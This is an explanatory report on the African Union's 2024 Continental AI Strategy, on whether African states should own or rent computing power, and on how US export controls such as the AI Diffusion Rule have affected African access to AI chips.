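# The African Union and African governments on AI sovereignty, computing power and foreign restrictions

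## The African Union's 2024 strategy and who speaks for Africa on AI

African governments want more control over the computers, data and models on which artificial intelligence (AI) depends, most of which belong to companies outside Africa. Their common reference point is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the foreign ministers of the union's 55 member states adopted in July 2024. Since then, ministers, researchers and the Smart Africa alliance of states have argued over whether African states should own computing power or secure access to computing power that others own. They have also argued over whether foreign safety rules and export controls (laws that require a government licence to send a product abroad) unfairly hold back African AI.

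### Basic terms

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once and are usually housed in data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model with enough compute. Models whose weights the developer publishes are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge for access, so a user in Lusaka or Tunis can use the model only as long as the developer keeps selling access.

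AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how people build, run and govern AI on its territory without needing permission from another state or a company. Data sovereignty is the narrower principle that data about a country's people and institutions falls under that country's law. Governments often interpret it as a duty to store the data in the country. For example, a health ministry might keep patient records on servers in its own capital but analyse them with software that a foreign supplier can switch off. It would then have considerable data sovereignty but little AI sovereignty.

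In April 2026, African ministers referred to both AI sovereignty and data sovereignty in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026). They called for AI sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem". Taken literally, no state has that, since even the United States depends on chips from Taiwanese factories. On data sovereignty, they recommended policies that support storing data locally, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code.

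### Who speaks, and with what authority

No single body speaks for Africa on AI. The AU Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, is the Union's highest organ. The Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, ranks below it and prepares its meetings, as the Ethiopian news agency ENA reported in *AU Executive Council Convenes in Addis Ababa to Shape Continental Strategy* (2026). Communication ministers have their own Specialised Technical Committee, whose tasks, according to the African Union, include developing common digital strategies and promoting public investment in infrastructure.

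The AU Commission, the Union's permanent secretariat, drafts texts, carries out the Executive Council's requests and, under the Continental Strategy, coordinates African participation in global debates on AI governance. How far it can speak for the Union is not always settled. The AU gained a permanent seat at the G20, the group of large economies, in September 2023. Ten months later, the Executive Council was still urging the Commission to define its own role there and the roles of finance ministers, central bank governors and AU agencies.

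AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, runs programmes but has no power to legislate. The African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024) assigned it to carry out a cybersecurity training agenda and explain the AU's data policy to member states. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) can advise and convene. It played a key role in founding an African research centre for AI in the Republic of Congo in 2022, whose stated aims include African sovereignty over digital tools. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 states that promotes a shared digital market, is separate from the AU. It has its own blueprint for AI and, more recently, its own Africa AI Council. Staff from all three organisations contributed to the Continental Strategy.

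National governments remain responsible for legislation, public budgets and data-protection enforcement, and an AU strategy does not bind them. In its decision adopting the strategy, the Executive Council "endorses" it and "requests" member states to support it (African Union, 2024). An AU treaty binds the states that ratify it, but ratification is slow. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, entered into force only in June 2023. By using a strategy instead, the AU avoids that wait but gives up legal force. The strategy assigns member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy.

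The adopting decision also contains a clause under which it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". This wording is standard, and the Council had attached much the same sentence to its February 2024 decision. The clause protects the AU's own budget and does not affect national budgets, but it means that the endorsement itself created no fund or new office.

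### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

Work on the strategy began in 2019, when communication ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. They asked member states to form a working group on AI that would study a common African stance, a continent-wide framework for training, and a think tank to assess and recommend joint projects. In November 2023, the ministers' committee met in Addis Ababa and approved a conceptual framework with the main elements of a strategy.

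In February 2024 the Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the Commission to "expedite" the full strategy and a roadmap for carrying it out. The Commission held online consultations in April on benefits, risks, capabilities and international cooperation, and finished a draft in May. More than 130 ministers and experts met online in June and endorsed the text unanimously, according to APAnews' *African ministers endorse landmark artificial intelligence strategy*. The Executive Council adopted it in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18–19 July 2024.

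The African Union's plan for more self-reliant AI was drafted with some outside money. In the acknowledgements of the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the African Union Commission credits UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, with "Technical and Financial support". The final version thanks UNESCO for technical support only. The sum may have been small, and most of the listed contributors are African officials and experts.

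### What the strategy contains on compute

The Continental Strategy has five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. The detailed chapters treat governance as a sixth. The focus areas are divided into fifteen action areas, most of which are about using AI in farming, health and schools, or about skills, ethics and safety. Three bear directly on who controls the underlying technology. The sixth action area covers datasets and supporting infrastructure, including high-performance computing, data centres and cloud services. The twelfth aims to speed up public and private investment, and the fifteenth promotes partnerships with the rest of the world to raise money and technical help.

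The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy covers compute mainly in section 2.4.3.1. It counts 5,364 larger data centres in 127 countries in 2023 and puts Africa's share at 1.8%, or about 97 facilities, compared with 15% of the world's population. Elsewhere it gives the population share as 18%, which is ten times the data centre share. According to section 2.4.3.1, existing facilities meet about 10% of African demand for data centres.

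Both figures point to a large gap, but neither measures computing power, since a data centre may hold thousands of GPUs or none. The passage treats both as evidence about storage. The 1.8% comes from an online directory of facilities, while the 10% has no source and no definition of demand. The strategy says only generally that most African countries lack powerful machines with advanced GPUs in their universities and research institutions. That is very likely true, but a finance minister couldn't tell from it how many GPUs are missing or what they would cost.

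The same section briefly discusses using other people's computers as an alternative to owning them. The strategy says international research networks could connect African scientists to computing power abroad, but "the lack of adequate bandwidth and data sovereignty regulations make it difficult". This could mean that such regulations are missing. However, the plural verb suggests that the regulations are themselves an obstacle, which also makes more sense because a rule that keeps data in the country keeps it off foreign supercomputers.

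On that reading, the AU recognised in 2024 that data sovereignty puts researchers without their own computers at a disadvantage. The strategy recommends that national data policies address localisation and cross-border transfers, but does not indicate how strict the rules should be. In 2026 the Peace and Security Council supported data localisation, which leans towards stricter rules. A government that follows the Council will need more domestic computing power or exceptions for research.

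The strategy concludes that it is "important to invest in compute resources and cloud computing resources", but three of the section's four high-level recommendations concern data policy, and the fourth is to "support analysis on the intersection between data infrastructure and AI in Africa". The associated actions are similar and include forums to encourage investment and more research on infrastructure needs.

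The AU's main text on AI identifies a shortage of compute but recommends studying it. There is a fair defence of this modest response. The 55 states differ enormously in electricity supply, connectivity and skills, and the strategy notes that power cuts are common in most of them, so generators are often the main source of power. Buying GPUs before anyone has studied where they could run would waste money. The Commission also has no authority to commit national budgets.

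### African money and foreign money

The strategy's clearest statement on sovereignty, in section 2.4.5, is that AI development in Africa should depend primarily on investment by African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". The same section describes finance from the African private sector as "insignificant".

Section 2.4.6.2 proposes mobilising international financial and technical assistance, including from technology companies that profit from African users' data. It also proposes a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine regional and international development money with private and philanthropic donations. In Accra, the Executive Council also called on the World Bank and two African lenders, the African Development Bank and Afreximbank, to mobilise resources for the strategy.

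The two sections do not strictly contradict each other, because "primarily" leaves room for outside funds. The obvious way to reconcile them would be a division of labour, with foreign donors paying for training and research, say, while African investors kept the data centres and the weights. The strategy does not propose this. It sets no minimum African share and names no asset that must stay in African hands, so almost any mix of funding would comply.

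Another problem with section 2.4.5 is that the source of funding does not determine who controls a system. A foreign grant can buy GPUs that a national university owns outright, and a government can spend its own tax revenue renting capacity that a foreign company may withdraw. Sovereignty depends more on the terms of the contract: who holds the machines, which country's law applies, and what happens if the supplier leaves.

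In February 2026 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google that covers AI, digital and cloud infrastructure. The African Union (2026) presented it as a way of building "sovereign digital capacity". The agreement easily fits section 2.4.6.2 and shows that the Commission has relied on that section in practice. It fits section 2.4.5 only if "sovereign" means having more capacity on the continent, whoever provides it, and many people use the word in a stricter sense.

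### What is absent

The Continental Strategy sets no target for compute, although its section on monitoring refers to the "targets of the continental AI strategy". It gives no number of GPUs, no amount of data-centre power and no date by which researchers in each region should have a machine to use. It has no budget either. In Section 3.2, under resource mobilisation, the AU and its members undertake to invest and to work with partners, but they name no sum. The strategy leaves budgets and specific targets to the national strategies.

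The strategy also does not mention export controls, such as foreign limits on chip sales. It attributes the gap between Africa and other regions to a lack of data, high-performance computers and skilled people, and also lists low investment and patchy internet use as obstacles. It does raise concerns about outside influence and warns that AI from abroad may undermine national sovereignty.

This omission is useful but limited evidence in the dispute over foreign restrictions. It suggests that in mid-2024 officials from across the continent saw money, electricity and skills as the binding constraints. But the text came six months before the US rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, and officials who hoped for American finance had reasons to be tactful.

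### Implementation so far

The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. Phase I, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the "core projects" start only in Phase II, in 2028. As of December 2026, Phase I is in its last month, and any continental compute project is more than a year away under the AU's schedule.

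Some of the preparatory work has taken place. The Executive Council had requested an African conference on AI in 2025, and in May of that year Ethiopia and the Commission held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa. It drew participants from over 40 African countries, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, a page from AU-PIDA, the Union's infrastructure programme. An AU advisory group on AI, which covers governance, peace and security, is at work. In February 2026 the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health.

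The items that involve money or a common position are further behind. In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the establishment" of an African Fund for AI, which would finance infrastructure and startups, and to explore a continental centre of excellence. It also asked for a Common African Position on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development to be completed. The ministers at Sharm El Sheikh had put a common stance first on their list seven years earlier.

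The strategy asks the Commission to write a five-year implementation plan, but there is little evidence about that plan. In an undated press release, reproduced in EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, the AU says it is already supporting member states through the plan. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policies, updated its entry, OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), in May and still listed the readiness index and the 2027 review as planned.

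Phase 1 has made the most progress on national strategies. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that Kenya and Nigeria have since published plans, while South Africa remains at the framework stage. Whitehead (2026) reports that Gabon is completing a strategy for 2026–2030 (*Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*) and that the East African Community, a regional bloc, has a draft before its ministers (*East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

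It is hard to tell how much of this is the AU's doing. Williams presents the Kenyan, Nigerian and Rwandan plans as continental guidance turned into national action, but Rwanda published its policy in 2023, a year before the Continental Strategy existed. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study that draws on a workshop in Nairobi with senior officials from 12 countries, reports that most African countries still have no national strategy and that those with one struggle to put it into effect. A shortage of qualified staff is a large part of the problem. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports that weak institutional capacity is now the main obstacle to responsible AI on the continent, and that governments have too few specialists who can assess an AI system or check compliance.

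Kenya's strategy for 2025–2030 and its roadmap are more concrete about infrastructure than the AU's text. In them, Kenya promises data centres, cloud capacity, and computing platforms and datasets for training models locally. However, the numerical target that Williams reports from them is for more than 100,000 km of fibre-optic cable by 2027.

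## Whether African states should own computing power or rent it

Kenya's plan for data centres and local computing platforms leaves open who would own the machines. Smart Africa and many ministers want AI hardware to be in Africa and under African control. Other officials and researchers think most states would do better to secure cheap, reliable access to machines that someone else has paid for.

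### The size of the gap

The newest traceable figures come from Guy Zibi, who runs the research firm Xalam Analytics. He estimates that Africa has 500 to 600 megawatts of working data-centre capacity (Okonji, 2026, *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*). He also estimates that Africa has about 0.2% of the world's AI compute and accounts for about 0.3% of the use of public cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet (The Guardian Nigeria, *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*).

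Africa's shares of cloud use and hardware are both tiny, which suggests that Africans lack affordable access as well as local machines. A customer in Dakar can rent a server in Frankfurt, so if the only problem were a lack of local machines, Africa's share of cloud use should be far above its share of hardware. The two measures are not strictly comparable, however.

Nobody has a reliable count of Africa's GPUs. The claim that there are "fewer than 1,000" circulates without a clear source. It cannot be true of all GPUs, since gaming computers contain them too, but it may once have been roughly right for recent data-centre chips. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) describes a public map of Africa's powerful computers as the first open-source effort to pool such data, so earlier totals probably involved a lot of guesswork.

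Recent purchases would make the claim out of date anyway. Strive Masiyiwa, the founder of the African technology company Cassava, said it had bought 12,000 Nvidia GPUs for five sites, according to the South African technology magazine ITWeb Brainstorm. Cassava launched the first of these sites, an "AI factory" in South Africa, in March 2026, but the number of chips bought does not show how many are running.

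The equally popular "5%" comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which analysed usage data on 11,000 data scientists from Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs in their offices and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with limits on use. Most of the 4% could afford only about $1,000 a month, which bought two hours a day on an ageing Nvidia A100 chip. The share of people on the network with enough compute was therefore probably below 5%.

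The claim has become broader as others have repeated it. ITWeb Brainstorm calls the analysis a survey, and the UN Development Programme's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* applies the 5% figure to African AI innovators in general. Zindi's members are not a random sample of those innovators, and the data are more than two years old. The data are decent evidence that most people on one large network lacked GPUs, but weak evidence about African companies or universities as a whole.

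### The case for ownership

In November 2025 Smart Africa announced its Africa AI Council, a 15-member body that advises on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Lacina Koné, the alliance's director general, said the council would help Africa become "a creator, not merely a consumer, of AI technologies", according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven members are ministers from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include African researchers and founders, but also executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange.

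The council first met in person in Barcelona in early March 2026, alongside a telecoms trade fair (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). On 5 March, Smart Africa announced a pilot with the Los Angeles company MeetKai under the council's oversight. We Are Tech Africa (2026) describes a plan to give five countries "sovereign AI stacks", meant to let governments control where they host data, how they develop models and which applications they run. The partners did not name the countries at the launch.

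Much of the argument for such projects is about security of supply. Blade Nzimande, South Africa's science minister, has said that technologies "must be understood as extensions of political and economic power", the news site ITWeb reports. On this view, a state that rents its AI gives a foreign government or company a way to put pressure on it. The suspension of US models in June 2026 made that worry harder to dismiss. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued more broadly before the Nairobi summit in May that access alone is not power, according to The Exchange Africa, a business news site.

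Ministers also want data sovereignty. At a forum in Cape Town in November 2025, Namibia's information minister, Emma Theofelus, called for sovereign compute "so sensitive information stays within our borders". In a joint communiqué issued there, representatives of Kenya, Malawi, Namibia, Nigeria and Uganda committed to developing shared AI infrastructure and urged African leaders to pool investment, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Sharing infrastructure would spread the cost, but it would also mean storing some countries' data in other countries.

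Participants at a UNECA meeting in Tangier in April 2026 discussed "data embassies", facilities in one country that store another country's data under that other country's law. These could suit small states that cannot afford a data centre, provided the host honours the agreement. Mozambique's communications minister, Américo Muchanga, said that governments must decide which data stays at home and which they can share, as allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) reports.

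Supporters of ownership also expect local hardware to keep more of AI's economic value in Africa. African and French leaders accepted this premise in Nairobi in May 2026, when they promised in *The Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration* (2026) to support "African-led ownership, hosting, processing, and value creation from data and AI systems". They also promised to mobilise investment in regional data centres and compute, support open-weight AI, and pursue "a third path for Africa" with less dependence on concentrated technological power. The declaration's AI section contains no budget or number of GPUs, and it provides for co-investment and co-governance with French firms.

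The economic premise is the weakest of these. Data centres create few permanent jobs, and their owners must replace servers and chips every few years, as *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* (Institute for Security Studies, African Futures) argues. Most of the money spent on a GPU goes to foreign chipmakers, whoever owns the building. Local hardware will keep value in Africa mainly if African companies use it to make things they could not have made on rented machines. Supporters have offered little evidence of that so far, although *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025) credits an Nvidia machine bought in 2018 with helping the Tunisian company InstaDeep to grow.

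### Foreign suppliers and weak grids

Many "sovereign" projects depend on the same companies they are supposed to provide independence from. MeetKai is American, and Cassava's chips come from Nvidia. The Kenyan data-centre operator iXAfrica is working with Oracle on the country's first public cloud region, according to the news site iAfrica. At the Cape Town forum, a Huawei executive recommended national computing centres on the Chinese model as a way to strengthen digital sovereignty. Huawei would presumably also benefit from such centres. Koné says Africa is open to deals with any supplier that can deliver GPUs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

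Ownership still has value despite this objection, because a foreign government would find it much harder to stop a university from using chips it already has than to block the next shipment. This protection lasts a few years, until the hardware wears out or falls too far behind. It is weaker if the system needs the vendor's software licence or remote support.

Computing power can also be African-owned without belonging to an African state. Cassava is a private company with five planned sites, and a ministry in Lilongwe that uses Cassava's GPUs in Cape Town will still be renting from a company abroad. Cassava had not announced its prices when ITWeb Brainstorm covered its plans.

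Electricity is a more immediate constraint. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion geothermal data centre in Kenya, which has since stalled. President William Ruto said that to switch it on "we would need to shut off power for half the country", according to TechCabal Insights' *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem*. Money was also an obstacle, because the companies wanted the Kenyan government to commit to buying computing capacity and it held back.

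South African operators have arranged their own power because the public supply is weak. Teraco is developing a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State and will send the electricity over the national network to its facilities in Johannesburg and Cape Town. Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* (2026) argues that such companies have in effect "privatised their own slice of the national grid".

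Africa Is a Country's *The grid inside the grid* (2026) makes the complaint more carefully. Private solar plants add generation and reduce reliance on coal, but they still need public substations and power lines, which are scarce. In May 2026 community groups challenged two Equinix data centres in Cape Town, which could together need up to 160 megawatts, because the applications gave too little information about electricity, water and backup power. The article does not oppose data centres, but argues that governments should publish the terms of these deals and require investment in the shared grid and local access to the computers. These conditions are reasonable, and a state that subsidises a data centre without them may get neither more electricity nor more computing power for its own researchers.

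### The case for renting

*AI at the EU–AU Summit*, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calls the case for large-scale AI infrastructure in Africa "far from clear-cut". It acknowledges the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, but argues that the continent is years away from having enough reliable power and that most Africans could not use the resulting services online. In 2023, 63% of Africans owned a mobile phone and only 37% used the internet.

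They suggest running chatbots over text messages and voice calls instead. By their figures, 100 chatbot exchanges cost about $0.09 in compute and $5.32 in text-message charges, so free GPUs would cut the cost of such a service by less than 2%, while cheaper text messages could cut it by far more. The argument is strong for services that deliver existing models to poor households, but weaker for building new models. The think tank itself notes that speech recognition gets 30–50% of words wrong in under-resourced languages such as Swahili, and fixing that takes local data and a lot of computing.

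The AU Commission's agreement with Google is an example of the access approach. Google is offering free access to its Gemini Pro model and its research tool NotebookLM, now with support for languages such as Amharic. The African Union announced that Google also aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030 and has launched a course for public officials. This could reach more people by 2030 than any GPU cluster the AU is likely to build. But a free service is also a good way to win customers, and the announcement does not guarantee future prices.

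One way to reduce such dependence is to use several suppliers. In an August 2026 interview with van Rooyen, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that the country must align with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*, 2026). His colleagues have dealt with companies in both countries. Minister Blade Nzimande met Huawei in China in July to strengthen cooperation (South African Government, *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei*, 2026). President Cyril Ramaphosa then took an investment pitch to Silicon Valley and wants practical AI initiatives within 90 days of the trip (van Rooyen, *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*, 2026).

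African states can stay neutral between the United States and China only while both accept it. Washington's AI supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, has 24 signatories, none of them African. South Africa is a founding member of Waico, a rival body led by China, and about 10 of its 29 founders are African. Malatsi says that Waico carries no binding commitments and that South Africa "is not choosing sides", but US officials say that countries cannot belong to both such a body and Pax Silica. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested*, warns that countries outside the pact could lose capital, chip allocations and processing deals. Those losses would hurt a state that wants to buy GPUs at least as much as one that wants to rent them.

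In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Jane Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposes that the United States offer Kenya the kind of formal bilateral agreement it has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The United States and Kenya have not signed one. Kenya would have some leverage, since the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Italy, India and China are all offering Africa money or partnerships. An agreement with a government could give Kenya firmer terms than a company's standard contract, but Munga's case is largely about the benefits to the United States, and a later US administration could lose interest.

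African developers have partly avoided the choice between owning and renting computing power. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that they choose models for affordability, access and agency, and that many have turned to Chinese open-weight models for these reasons rather than out of loyalty to China. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, need less compute to run and fit on phones.

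A developer who holds a model's weights can move them to another rented server if the first supplier raises its prices. This gives many of the benefits of ownership without the cost of a data centre. But the developer still needs someone to supply a GPU, and depends on foreign companies to keep publishing good models.

### Price and terms when others own the machines

Manouan and colleagues note that cloud companies usually expect an international bank card, but only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Mobile money is far more common, but most cloud platforms do not accept it. Prices are mainly in dollars, so when the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi falls, local customers pay more even if the dollar price stays the same.

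Using distant servers adds delay. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements of 74 to 84 milliseconds for a round trip from Africa to Amazon or Microsoft cloud servers, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds in Europe and North America. The delay can disrupt a spoken conversation with a chatbot but hardly affects training, which may run for days without anyone waiting for a reply.

Donated cloud credits avoid the payment problem, but according to Tsado and Lee, African researchers rarely get newer GPUs, often have to wait until American users are offline, and run out of credits within months. Local engineers also miss the chance to learn how to run a cluster. Mobile-money payments and longer commitments would solve some of these problems without any African state buying a GPU, but the supplier would still decide whether to offer them.

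### When owning becomes cheaper

A GPU costs its owner nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, while a renter pays only for the hours used. For an owner, the cost of each GPU-hour used is therefore the total cost of the cluster divided by the number of GPU-hours used. Owning becomes cheaper than renting once that number exceeds the cluster's total cost divided by the hourly rental price of a GPU.

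In an example from Tsado and Lee, two hours a day on an A100 costs $1,000 a month, or about $16.40 an hour. They also estimate that $1 million spent on GPUs in Africa could serve 15 startups for ten hours a day over five years. That is 150 GPU-hours a day, or about 274,000 in total, at $3.65 each.

| GPU-hours used per day | Share of planned use | Owned, per hour | Rented, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
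| 15 | 10% | $36.50 | $16.40 |
| 33 | 22% | $16.40 | $16.40 |
| 75 | 50% | $7.30 | $16.40 |
| 150 | 100% | $3.65 | $16.40 |

On these figures, owning becomes cheaper than renting once the machines get about 22% of their planned use. If they last three years instead of five, the threshold rises to about 37%. Electricity may be an extra cost, since Tsado and Lee mention it separately for people with their own GPUs.

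The rental price is the least reliable figure. In another example, Tsado and Lee describe startups paying $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour for the same chip. They may have used the price of a whole server, since some cloud companies rent A100s only in groups of eight. If both rental prices are for eight chips and the owned figure is for one, a rented chip costs only $2 to $4 an hour. Owning would then save money only at close to full planned use, if at all. The prices also date from 2024. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, works on schemes to install GPUs in Africa. A ministry should get new quotes before relying on the 22% figure.

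Whether African clusters would be busy enough is uncertain. Tsado and Miller estimate unmet demand for training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years, which about 270 GPUs could supply if they ran day and night. Cassava's 12,000 GPUs could meet it in less than a month. That estimate leaves out the computing needed to run finished models, and cheaper GPUs would attract new users. Cassava itself expects to meet only a fraction of the continent's needs. Even so, Tsado and Miller report that many data-centre operators already have under-used racks.

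Small shared clusters with committed users look safer than large national ones, and governments can rent extra computing power when demand peaks. Manouan and colleagues recommend a similar mix of local machines and cloud services. Foreign public computers can also help. In UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), Italy's ambassador to Kenya refers to 1.5 million GPU-hours distributed with Cineca, an Italian computing centre. That is about a fifth of Tsado and Miller's estimate of unmet demand.

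The risk of idle machines probably also explains why Microsoft and G42 wanted guaranteed payments from Kenya. A government that agrees to such terms pays for unused capacity much as an owner would, but the GPUs still belong to the companies.

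## How US export controls have affected African countries

Most of the GPUs that African states own or rent are American designs, and US export law applies to them anywhere in the world. The most ambitious use of that law, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect. A much narrower order in June 2026 cut African users off from the US company Anthropic's two most advanced models for 18 days.

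### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), the rule covered chips scoring at least 4,800 on a US scale of processing performance, along with some slower chips that perform well for their size. Nvidia's A100, an ageing chip that African startups were renting in 2024, scores just under 5,000, so the rule would have covered it as well as the newest chips.

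The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, none of them African, could buy almost freely: Canada, twelve European countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The African countries in this tier were the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. About one in seven Africans lives in these eight countries. Because of the embargoes, they already faced licence requirements for AI chips before the rule.

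All other countries went into the middle tier, including the other 46 African members of the United Nations. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, so more than a third of them were African. Through 2027, each could import AI chips equivalent in performance to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and security policies with those of the United States.

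Some chips would not have counted towards the cap. Sellers could have supplied a buyer with up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would have been enough for any African university and nearly every startup. Larger buyers could have applied for approval as trusted data-centre operators, but the terms depended on where they were headquartered. A US or allied company could have got a single authorisation to build data centres in any country not under embargo, while a Kenyan or Nigerian company could have got one only for specified locations. Microsoft might therefore have found it easier than a Kenyan competitor to fill a data centre in Nairobi with Nvidia chips, which would have been awkward for governments that want African ownership.

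The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight ones. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to a company in Accra, but the company's staff could still have used the model over the internet.

### Withdrawal and the present rules

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The official in charge, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement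 staff not to apply the rule.

However, the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion during that time about which parts still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, guidance from May 2026 clarified that sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips were going elsewhere. That requirement would cover chips supplied to a Zimbabwean bank's subsidiary in Johannesburg.

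The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026 and restored the older system of licences for particular groups of countries. Nine African states are in the groups that need licences: Egypt and the eight under embargo. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the Bureau's official country table, places Egypt in Country Group D, and Egypt's missile-technology listing brings it under the chip controls. For the other 45 African members of the United Nations, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement, but a seller shipping GPUs to Lagos or Nairobi must still check who owns the buyer and who will use the machines.

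### One country's cap and a continent's chips

The available estimates of Africa's GPU stock are rough, but all are small compared with the cap. If the popular claim of "fewer than 1,000" were right, a single middle-tier country could have imported 50 times as many GPUs as the whole continent has. Cassava's purchase of 12,000 GPUs for five sites is about a quarter of one country's allowance, if each chip is roughly equal to an H100. Guy Zibi's estimate that Africa has 0.2% of the world's AI compute implies a larger stock, in the tens of thousands of H100-equivalents if the world total is in the tens of millions, but this would be spread over more than 50 countries.

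Buying the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would have cost $1.5 billion at around $30,000 each, excluding the cost of a building. That is more than the entire budget of the stalled Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya. With servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts, about an eighth of the data-centre capacity now operating in Africa.

Before January 2025, most African countries could buy advanced chips without a US licence. In practice they could do so again after the US withdrew its January 2025 rule, which it had never enforced. They bought very few chips in either period. Because the shortage existed before the rule, the rule cannot explain it, and a lack of money and electricity almost certainly limited purchases more.

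The rule could still have done harm, because even an order far below a national cap could need a licence. Cassava's 12,000 GPUs average 2,400 a site, which would exceed the exemption for small orders if they arrived in one year, so the company might have had to wait for approval in several countries. Lenders dislike such delays, and they may also have hesitated to finance a data centre whose expansion depended on a foreign licence. Nobody seems to have measured whether any African project lost money this way in the four months before the rule's withdrawal.

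A cap that looks generous today could also have become restrictive. Companies elsewhere now plan single sites with more than 50,000 advanced chips, and one such site in South Africa or Morocco could have used up the country's allowance. But the original cap ran only through 2027, and a later administration could have raised it.

### The argument over the tiers

The US justified the tiers on security grounds. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accept safety and security conditions. China cannot freely buy the best US chips, so Chinese companies have reason to obtain them through third countries. If the controls covered only China, US officials would have to track down front companies in one country after another.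 A worldwide cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one place, even where officials have not identified a smuggler.

This is a reasonable argument for watching large shipments, but a weaker one for putting Ghana and Botswana in a lower tier than Spain, since a country's tier did not depend on evidence that anyone there had diverted chips. The exemption for small orders softened the practical effect but did not change the ranking.

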